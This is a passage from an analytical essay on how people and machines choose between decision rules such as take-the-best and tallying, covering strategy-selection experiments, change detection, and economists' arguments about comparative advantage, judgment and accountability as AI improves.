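| Weights of the cues | A's total | B's total | Take-the-best picks | Tallying picks |
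|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 6 | 4 | A, correctly | B, wrongly |
| 4, 3, 3 | 4 | 6 | A, wrongly | B, correctly |

In the first row, each weight is larger than all the later ones together, so take-the-best always agrees with the full sum. In the second row, the weights are similar, which favours tallying. Sometimes only the order of the weights matters. If A has the first and third cues and B has only the second, then counting the cues in order of importance gives running totals of 1, 1, 2 for A and 0, 1, 1 for B. A never falls behind, so A has the higher weighted sum under any weights that keep the cues in that order.

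As a rough guide, Neth and Gigerenzer expect simple rules to do well when uncertainty is high, there are many options and relevant data are scarce. Katsikopoulos reports that across 64 classification tasks, tallying and fast-and-frugal trees were each only half a percentage point behind CART. CART did better than the heuristics on easy tasks, where errors were rare, but worse on hard ones.

### If the choice follows a rule

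A program can check conditions like these. For example, it can test whether one cue dominates by comparing each cue's weight with the sum of the later weights. If people choose rules by conditions that someone can state, a machine can use the same conditions. If nobody can state how people choose, the only evidence defenders of human judgment can offer that people choose well is their results.

Gigerenzer's group would find it hard to reject the first half of the dilemma, because the group already requires heuristics to be explicit algorithms. Neth and Gigerenzer list "How do we select heuristics?" among the questions this requirement raises, and by their own standard a good answer would be another algorithm.

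Marewski, Katsikopoulos and Guercini (2024), in *Simon's scissors*, offer 13 "meta-heuristics for decision-makers", which are rules for discovering new heuristics, not for choosing among them. One is to ask experienced people in unrelated professions whether they use the same rule. The one closest to the problem of choice is for researchers to model when people rely on which tool. A researcher who succeeded would have described how people choose, and a program could then follow the same method.

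Marewski and colleagues also suggest a middle way through the dilemma, which is guidance too vague for an algorithm but still useful. They count principles such as "First listen, then speak" as heuristics, since this one helps a boss find out what junior colleagues really think. They suggest that vagueness may be an advantage because it lets a principle fit many messy situations. They also think that narratives help people recognise patterns and select strategies. This is a fair objection to a program that needs numbers, but it has less force against language models, which take instructions in ordinary language, such as Metaculus's reminder to its bots to favour the status quo. Whether a model would use a vague principle at the right moment as often as a good manager is again an empirical question.

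A skill may be real even if nobody can explain it, as when people recognise faces. Machines can have such skills too. Jagadish and colleagues trained a neural network on invented problems, and it switched between something like take-the-best and something like tallying to suit the problem, without being programmed to.

### Rules for applying rules

Using rules to choose rules raises an older philosophical problem. Immanuel Kant pointed out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that a general rule does not settle which cases it covers. We could add a second rule to decide that, but then we would need a third rule for applying the second, and so on without end. Kant concluded that judgment, the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule, is a talent that people can practise but cannot acquire from instruction. A doctor may know all the rules of medicine and still misapply them.

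Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a teacher who trains a pupil to count up in twos. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can interpret those explanations oddly too. Wittgenstein responded that following a rule can't always depend on interpreting it, and that at some point people simply act as they were trained to.

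Psychologists met the same regress when they proposed that people choose a strategy by weighing its costs and benefits. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, objects that people would need a strategy for this weighing and a way of choosing that strategy. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, add the practical objection that a complete cost-benefit analysis would usually take much longer than just using the most accurate strategy.

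People face the same regress as machines. A hospital program that uses a decision tree for patients with chest pain has to classify "a tight feeling" as chest pain or not, and no list of rules will cover everything patients say. A doctor has to make the same decision. If the regress stopped machines from applying rules, it would also stop people, who plainly do apply them. In both cases the regress ends in something that acts without needing another rule. For the doctor this is a trained habit, and for the computer it is a circuit that carries out an instruction.

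A Kantian could reply that the regress of rules for applying rules is better ended by human talent than by a machine. That may be true of some decisions, but the regress gives no reason to think so. A follower of Wittgenstein could object that a computer doesn't follow rules, because it doesn't belong to a community that treats some ways of applying them as correct and others as mistakes. This objection is about what it means to follow a rule, and it leaves open whether the doctor or the program chooses better.

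### How people learn which rule pays

In 2006 Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed a theory of choice that avoids the regress, because in it people don't reason about their strategies at all. Each strategy has a score, and

probability of using a strategy = its score / sum of all the scores.

When a strategy earns a reward, the reward is added to its score. People therefore drift towards whatever has paid.

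Rieskamp tested the theory on data from an experiment that Ben Newell and colleagues had published in 2003. In each of 180 rounds, 24 people judged which of two companies' shares would do better. They could buy up to six cues for a penny each, and a correct answer earned 7 pence. Someone who bought all six could make at most a penny, while guessing without any cues earned 3.5 pence on average. People could have worked out at the start that they should buy very little. Yet in the early rounds, their choices most resembled those of someone weighing all the cues, and take-the-best described them better only later.

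Rieskamp estimated that the average person began with 59% of the total score on weighing the cues and 41% on take-the-best, and that this total equaled the amount 18 correct answers would add. By those estimates, ten correct answers with take-the-best would raise its share to 62%.

People adjust fairly well to a new task. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews 11 experimental conditions with tasks new to the participants. People used take-the-best more in conditions where its payoff was higher relative to that of weighing all the cues, with a correlation of 0.83.

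In a 2006 experiment, Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer tested what happens when conditions change. They had 120 people repeatedly choose among three companies' shares, with each piece of information costing 4% of the gain. Take-the-best paid better for some participants, and weighing all the cues paid better for others. After 80 choices, the researchers reversed which strategy paid better for half of the participants. The table shows the share of people who used the better-paying strategy at the time, according to Rieskamp's reanalysis.

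| | Where take-the-best paid better | Where weighing all the cues paid better |
|---|---|---|
| First 80 choices | 79% | 58% |
| Next 80, conditions unchanged | 77% | 70% |
| Next 80, conditions reversed | 65% | 27% |

Only about a quarter of the people who should have started weighing all the cues did so. In their own analysis, Bröder and Schiffer counted more variants of weighing and found the opposite pattern, in which people failed to switch to take-the-best. The direction of the inertia therefore depends on how researchers classify the choices, but there was a good deal of it in both analyses. People whose conditions changed didn't slow down afterward, although they had taken longer over their first choices. Half of them got a hint that conditions had changed, but it barely helped.

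Rieskamp argues that people stick with the old strategy because it has built up a high score, and because those who rarely try the alternative are slow to find out that it has become better. But his theory predicts more inertia than people showed. After the 80 choices that people made under the new conditions, the simulated learner needed about 100 more before it preferred the better strategy. Rieskamp then let the scores fade by a fixed share each round. At the average estimated rate of 7%, after ten rounds a reward of 100 counts for only about 48. The fading version switched more as people did, but once Rieskamp had penalised it for its extra parameter, the original version still described 90 of the 120 participants better.

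Bröder and Newell think that choosing the strategy is the most demanding part of a new decision. In one experiment where take-the-best had a slightly higher payoff, 60% of people used it, compared with only 26% of those who also had to count the nines in a stream of digits. The distracted people could still weigh all the cues, so they seem to have had trouble working out which strategy had the higher payoff. This is awkward for Gigerenzer, because it suggests that a second task easily disrupts the step on which people's advantage is supposed to depend, and it would not disrupt a program.

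These experiments were short and used at most three options and six cues. They also gave participants little information. The hint told them only that something had changed, whereas the neighbour in the crocodile story tells the parent what has changed. People may also have no toolbox to choose from. Bröder and Newell describe a rival theory, in which people always use one process, gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold. People with a low threshold appear to use take-the-best, and people with a high one appear to weigh everything. If this theory is right, choosing a strategy means adjusting one number, which is even easier to program.

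### How experts choose

When a complex model loses to a simple rule, a person usually chose the complex model. Google's engineers chose one for their flu program and made it more complex when it failed. *Reply to commentaries* describes a similar case at the bank Goldman Sachs. In 2014 the bank's model predicted that Brazil would win the football World Cup, but Germany won. For 2018 its economists added data on individual players, ran a million simulations and again picked Brazil, but France won.

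A single tournament is a poor test of any forecaster, since the best team often loses. Katsikopoulos and colleagues are more interested in how the experts reacted to failure. They sum up the engineers' and economists' approach as the heuristic "When a model fails, make the data bigger and the model more complex". This can be a good rule in a stable environment, but in both cases people chose to apply it where they think it didn't fit. *Reply to commentaries* also cites a simple trend model that forecast COVID-19 cases in Austria more accurately than the government's expert advisers, who had combined several elaborate models.

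Experts can also stick to a rule that is too simple. Katsikopoulos describes 1,053 incidents involving civilians at NATO checkpoints in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009. In 1,020 of them, the soldiers seem to have relied on one cue, whether the approaching car obeyed their instructions. The incidents left 204 civilians dead or injured. Researchers then consulted military experts and built the tree that also includes threat cues, which they estimate would have cut that number to 78. They got this estimate by applying the tree to old reports, so it is less certain than a trial result.

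Researchers who favour simple rules collected these examples and had good reason to look for failures of complex models, so the examples can't show how often experts choose badly. But Gigerenzer's best evidence for simple rules is also evidence against his confidence in people's ability to choose them. The experienced decision theorists who expected take-the-best to do much worse than regression made the same kind of mistake.

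### Machines that choose between rules

Computer scientists have studied how to choose a method since 1976, when the American mathematician John Rice set out the algorithm selection problem. The task is to find a rule that chooses among several algorithms, based on measurable features of each problem, and gives the best results across a collection of problems. In 2007 a program called SATzilla won several medals in an international competition for solving logic problems. It measured features of each problem, used them to predict how long various existing solvers would take, and ran the one with the shortest predicted time.

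Lieder and Griffiths explain human choices in much the same way. In their model, people learn to predict how accurate and how slow each strategy will be on a problem with certain features, and then choose the strategy with the highest

value = expected reward − cost of one second × expected number of seconds.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points. Take-the-best is right 70% of the time and takes 2 seconds, while weighing all the cues is right 75% of the time and takes 10 seconds. If each second reduces the score by 1 point, take-the-best averages 68 points and weighing the cues averages 65. If each second reduces it by only 0.2 points, weighing the cues averages 73 and take-the-best averages 69.6.

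In Rieskamp and Otto's theory, people learn which strategy works best on average in an environment. In Lieder and Griffiths's theory, people can also learn to choose different strategies for different problems, including new ones. Lieder and Griffiths report that their theory better explains how people choose a method for sorting a list, among other tasks. They took the idea from research on how AI programs should use their computing time. They have also published their code, so a program can already choose strategies in this way.

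Other methods detect that a rule has stopped working. A standard one goes back to the British statistician E. S. Page, who published it in 1954 for checking the quality of factory goods. A shop that usually sells 10 crates a week could use it to notice a rise in demand. Each week it calculates

new total = old total + (sales − 10) − 1,

and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The 1 is an allowance for ordinary ups and downs. An alarm sounds when the total passes 4. If the shop sells 11, 9, 13, 13 and 13 crates, the totals are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the alarm sounds in the third week of higher sales. With a threshold of 1 it would have sounded in the first, but so would a false alarm after any single week of 13. A shopkeeper who watches the same figures by eye faces the same trade-off between speed and false alarms.

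### A card game with a changing rule

Language models have taken a classic test of whether people notice that a rule has changed. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player matches each item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number of symbols. The player isn't told which feature to match, only whether each match was right. After eight correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

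*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* compared five models with 120 people, most of them students, over 64 rounds. The instructions told both groups that the rule could change, but not when or how. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made significantly more correct matches than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are much more capable.

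Except for DeepSeek-R1, the models erred mainly by keeping the old rule after it had changed. They therefore showed some of the inertia of Bröder and Schiffer's participants, but they made fewer errors unrelated to the old rule than the people did. The models also had all their earlier choices and results listed in the prompt, while the people apparently had to remember theirs.

The researchers' benchmark for good play is to keep the current attribute after a correct match and switch after a wrong one, which takes one line of code. Choosing the rule is easy in this game because there are only three possible rules and the feedback is never wrong. Once a player has found the rule, an error proves that it has changed. In forecasting, a good rule is often wrong even when nothing has changed.

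### What past data cannot show

Choosing between rules matters little when they do about equally well. *Reply to commentaries* tested flu forecasts that add some share of the latest trend, trying every share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the average error stayed between 0.172 and 0.198 percentage points. When rules differ a lot, past results usually show which one is better. A person's skill in choosing would matter most around a break in the pattern, when past results favor the wrong rule.

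A forecaster can't predict a new kind of break from past figures alone. Suppose flu has stayed at 2% of doctor visits for ten weeks in two countries, and next week it will jump to 5% in one and stay at 2% in the other. Any forecaster with only those ten figures, whether a person, a simple rule or a large AI model, must make the same forecast for both countries, and the two errors will add up to at least three percentage points.

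Testing a model on old data left out of its training doesn't solve the problem, because those data usually come from the same conditions as the training data. *Reply to commentaries* contrasts such tests with predictions about a different population, such as the future, in which something like the swine flu can happen. Katsikopoulos and colleagues doubt that stricter selection of variables can deal with such shocks.

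A forecaster can predict a break from past data if similar breaks have happened often. For example, a player who noticed that the card game always changed its rule after eight correct matches could switch before making an error. When breaks are less regular, the forecaster needs information from outside the series.

Some arithmetic shows how much that information is worth. Suppose that a rule is right 80% of the time in normal conditions and 50% of the time after a break. A wrong answer is then 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times as likely after a break as before one, so each wrong answer multiplies the odds of a break by 2.5. Compare a forecaster who starts with a 1% suspicion of a break with one who has heard about a lockdown and starts at 30%:

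| Wrong answers in a row | Probability of a break, starting at 1% | Probability of a break, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 2% | 52% |
| 3 | 14% | 87% |
| 5 | 50% | 98% |

A forecaster who knows about the lockdown has good reason to switch rules after one error, while one who doesn't know needs about five. This may be why the crowd in Germany adjusted faster than the models in November 2020. To choose better than a machine, a person would need a reason to expect a break in the pattern, and the machine would have to lack that reason or give it too little weight. A health official who knows that the criteria for flu tests will change next week has such a reason before any figures change, as does a manager who is about to raise her own prices.

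A person who has the information must also judge whether it matters, as in the crocodile and Volvo examples. Someone who takes every story as seriously as the crocodile one will keep abandoning good rules, just as experts who are free to override a formula find too many reasons to do so.

Her suspicions don't have to be right most of the time, though. Suppose that switching rules after a real break saves 3 points of error, and that switching when nothing has changed costs 0.5. She gains on average if

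share of suspicions that are right × 3 > share that are wrong × 0.5,

which holds if more than one in seven is right. This is the best case for human choice, because a person who is usually wrong about change could still improve on a program that never expects it. She would have to do better than a program that also reads the news, and she can't tell from memory whether her suspicions pass even the lower bar, since people remember the crocodiles better than the false alarms. She could find out by writing down each suspicion before the figures arrive, as Dawes advised clinicians to do with their predictions about patients.

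## Can people have a comparative advantage without being better at anything?

Suppose the manager records her suspicions for a year and learns that a news-reading program is better at spotting changes than she is. Her company might still be right to leave some decisions to her, because the program may have more valuable work to do. Economists call this comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries.

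People often use "comparative advantage" to mean being better at something. Forbes (2024), in a review that shares the title *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* with Gigerenzer's book, says that people and machines each have a "comparative advantage" in some decisions, then describes where each does better. Economists call that an absolute advantage. Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* uses the textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend making deals.

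### A person who is worse at everything

Suppose a company's machine can make 100 sales forecasts in an hour or check 50 forecasts for mistakes in the data. In the same hour, an employee can make 2 forecasts or check 4.

| | Forecasts per hour | Checks per hour | Forecasts given up for each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Employee | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The employee is 50 times slower than the machine at forecasting and more than 12 times slower at checking. She still has the comparative advantage in checking, because she could make only half a forecast in the time she takes for one check, while the machine could make two in the time it takes.

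Say the company needs four checks this hour. If the machine does them, they take 0.08 hours, or about five minutes. It makes 92 forecasts in the remaining time and the employee makes 2, for a total of 94. If the employee does the checks instead, the machine makes 100 forecasts, so the company gets six more even though she checks more slowly than the machine.

The comparative advantage argument for human work does not depend on evidence about heuristics. It would hold even if every study had found that people forecast badly, so it can't support the claim that they forecast well.

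### Machine time has to be scarce

If the company needs only 50 forecasts, the machine makes them in half an hour and does the four checks in the next five minutes. The employee then adds nothing, because the machine has time to do both tasks.

Economists disagree about whether machine time will stay scarce. Noahpinion argues that it will, because a society with more AI is richer and finds more uses for it. In one example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. It is best for the AI to do the engineering and the person to see the patient, even though the AI is the better doctor. Noahpinion says this outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Horses were good at pulling things, but they needed city land and human care that had other uses, and cars replaced them. People could lose out in a similar way if data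 centres took too much of the energy and land.

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) works out when machine time would become worthless. Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of tasks worth $100 each, so giving it a task yields $80 on average. Somebody must turn a messy need into a clear task, supply the data and verify the result. If this work costs $30 per task, companies keep creating tasks until all the machines are busy, and the machine time for each task is worth the remaining $50. If it costs $90, companies stop creating tasks, some machines stand idle, and machine time is free. If the AI can also work without a person, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, while people who know more handle the cases it can't solve.

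### Low pay and lost steps

The employee's four checks save the company 0.08 machine hours, which limits her pay. If a machine hour costs $100, the company will pay her at most $8 an hour for checking. If it costs $2, the limit is 16 cents. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, gives the general rule for tasks on which AI can replace people:

hourly wage ≤ AI hours that replace one human hour × chip hours per AI hour × rent of a chip for an hour.

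Zhu uses chip prices from 2024 and 2025 to calculate illustrative limits of about $1 to $10 an hour for work that needs a leading model, and 5 to 20 cents an hour where a small model is enough. People can still earn more by moving to tasks that AI makes more valuable. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that this is no longer possible once machines can do every task, and that the effective returns to labour and capital then become equal.

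In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more hopeful about wages. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group earn at least as much as before advanced AI, because some of them could otherwise keep producing the old way. Particular groups can still lose, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

Restrepo also explains why the neat division of labour between people and machines breaks down. Suppose that the company needs one check for every ten forecasts and keeps buying machines:

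| Machines | Forecasts per hour | Checks needed | Checks by the employee | Her share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 7% |
| 10 | 840 | 84 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 8,340 | 834 | 4 | 0.08% |

She keeps her comparative advantage in checking throughout, but with 100 machines she does fewer than one check in 200. Machines have to do the rest because one person can't do them all.

A company may even give AI a step that a person does more cheaply. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that when AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last one. Suppose a data scientist can analyse some figures in 5 minutes and needs 10 minutes to check anything AI produces. The AI gets the analysis right 80% of the time and the written report right 90% of the time, and it starts again whenever it fails.

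- If the AI does only the analysis, the checks take 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 minutes on average, so she is better off doing it herself.
- If she does the analysis and the AI writes the report, she spends 5 + 10 / 0.9 = 16.1 minutes.
- If the AI does both and she checks only the report, she spends 10 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 13.9 minutes.

The analysis goes to the AI, although she would do it herself if it were a separate job. In data on how people use AI at work, Demirer and colleagues found that a step is more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it do.

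Comparative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee people any particular kind of decision, such as forecasting or hiring. It may not even favour the kind of expert Gigerenzer has in mind. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model in which the people who keep their jobs as AI improves are good at coordinating others but poor at the work itself. The more productive workers lose their jobs, and both groups' wages fall.

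### Deciding what outcomes are worth

People may also have reasons to keep work that machines do better and more cheaply. *What Will Remain for People to Do* lists two: customers may prefer a person, and some decisions may require a person's moral judgment. Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is very strong, since few parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

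The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a different case for human judgment. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), they use "judgment" to mean working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. By contrast, psychologists who compare clinical and mechanical judgment study how well people predict.

Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose a program predicts a 5% chance of fraud, and approving a fraudulent payment would cost the bank $100. The expected loss from approving is 0.05 × $100 = $5. Refusing has a cost too, because 95% of such customers are honest and some will be annoyed enough to leave. If annoying an honest customer costs the bank $3, the expected loss from refusing is 0.95 × $3 = $2.85, and the bank should refuse. If it costs $20, the expected loss is $19, and the bank should approve. The prediction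 is the same in both cases, so the bank needs someone to judge how much an annoyed customer matters.

The studies of simple rules provide almost no evidence about this kind of judgment, because the researchers decided what counted as a good result before making their comparisons. For instance, a person had to specify for the FFTrees software how bad it was to miss a sick patient.

Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than show, that only people can make such judgments. Their reason is that AI had no way to work out what people value beyond simple experiments. Agrawal still holds in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025) that only people can weigh values and trade-offs.

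Even if that is right, a person may need to make each judgment only once. After the bank settles on $20, a program can use that figure for millions of payments. Agrawal and colleagues also doubt that the most complex and unpredictable situations should go to people. When nobody can predict what will happen, people fall back on a default or a heuristic, and a machine can follow the same rule. They expect human judgment to matter most in situations that are predictable but too rare for anyone to have worked out the best action in advance. Gigerenzer gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to solve uncertain problems oneself.

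A more serious objection is that machines may learn what people value. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to convey their preferences about risky choices to an AI agent, either by writing instructions or by letting it see their past choices. The agent predicted later choices better from past choices for about half of the people, better from written instructions for a quarter, and equally well from either for the rest. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to take over more and more of the judgment that economic models reserve for people.

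But predicting a choice is different from deciding what matters. A person's past choices include mistakes, and an agent that copies the choices may copy the mistakes too. Many judgments also involve conflicts between people. The $20 figure measures only what an annoyed customer costs the bank, and the customer may think her embarrassment at the till should count for more. An agent that knew both sides' preferences perfectly would still have to decide how to weigh them.

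### Answering for a decision

If a loan officer turns someone down unfairly, the applicant can demand an explanation, and the bank can discipline the officer. A program can produce an explanation, but it has no job or reputation to lose. This is a reason to have a person responsible for a decision even when the program is more accurate.

Accountability already helps keep some people in work. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and a year later the model CheXNet beat radiologists on some tests. But in 2025 Garicano reported that demand and pay for radiologists had never been higher. He attributes this partly to the variety of real cases and partly to liability, since someone has to be legally responsible. Where each case requires a person, people stay in work even if machine time is free.

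Simple rules can help the people who have to answer for decisions. As Forbes notes, if the police search someone's home, the owner may dislike the reason but can argue with it. An official who relies on an opaque program may have no reason to give. Forbes describes a contest to predict which borrowers would default, where a team from Duke University built a transparent tool that predicted at least as well as the other entries. Results like this suggest that officials can be accountable without losing much accuracy. They can answer for a transparent rule even if a computer applies it.

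A company can also take responsibility for its program by paying damages, and it can insure against them. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell AI's results with a guarantee. Such a guarantee would compensate victims, though some also want a person to admit a mistake.

The person who answers for a decision may also be unable to check it properly. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI's output will grow faster than people's ability to check it, and that companies that automate junior jobs will have fewer experienced staff to do the checking. In 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Hertzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road at night. A safety driver was behind the wheel, and Forbes notes that a vigilant one could have prevented the crash. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

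### Deciding for oneself

Gigerenzer's concern about control applies most clearly to people's decisions about their own lives. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, he says he wants "freedom of informed choice", which requires people to understand their options as well as have them. He thinks most people are misinformed about cancer screening, for example. He prefers boosting, his institute's term for teaching people to decide well, to nudging, which steers them towards the choice someone else thinks best. Simple rules are useful here because people can learn a rule made up of three questions and challenge it.

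Gigerenzer combines this with the claim that algorithms are much less accurate than companies say. That claim gets weaker as AI improves, but the right to choose one's own job or spouse doesn't depend on how accurate algorithms are, and the studies of simple rules aren't evidence for or against that right.

People can freely choose to take a program's advice, and good advice may help them get what they want. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose algorithms that act as "thought partners", helping people reach the choice they would make after careful thought with all the available information, while leaving the decision to them. This seems compatible with informed choice, as long as people can see why the program recommends something and can easily refuse.

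Learning what people want is harder when programs have already shaped their tastes. Gigerenzer says that about 75% of the videos people watch on YouTube come from recommendations. A program that learned someone's tastes from their viewing history would partly be learning the effects of earlier recommendations. People also discover what they like by choosing, and Forbes remarks that in dating this discovery is often the point of meeting others.

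The right to decide for oneself covers only some of the decisions that Gigerenzer discusses. A patient can refuse a treatment that a program recommends, since she bears most of the consequences. A judge who sets bail or a manager who rejects a job applicant is deciding about someone else, and that person's claim to an accurate decision may be stronger than the judge's or manager's claim to make it personally.
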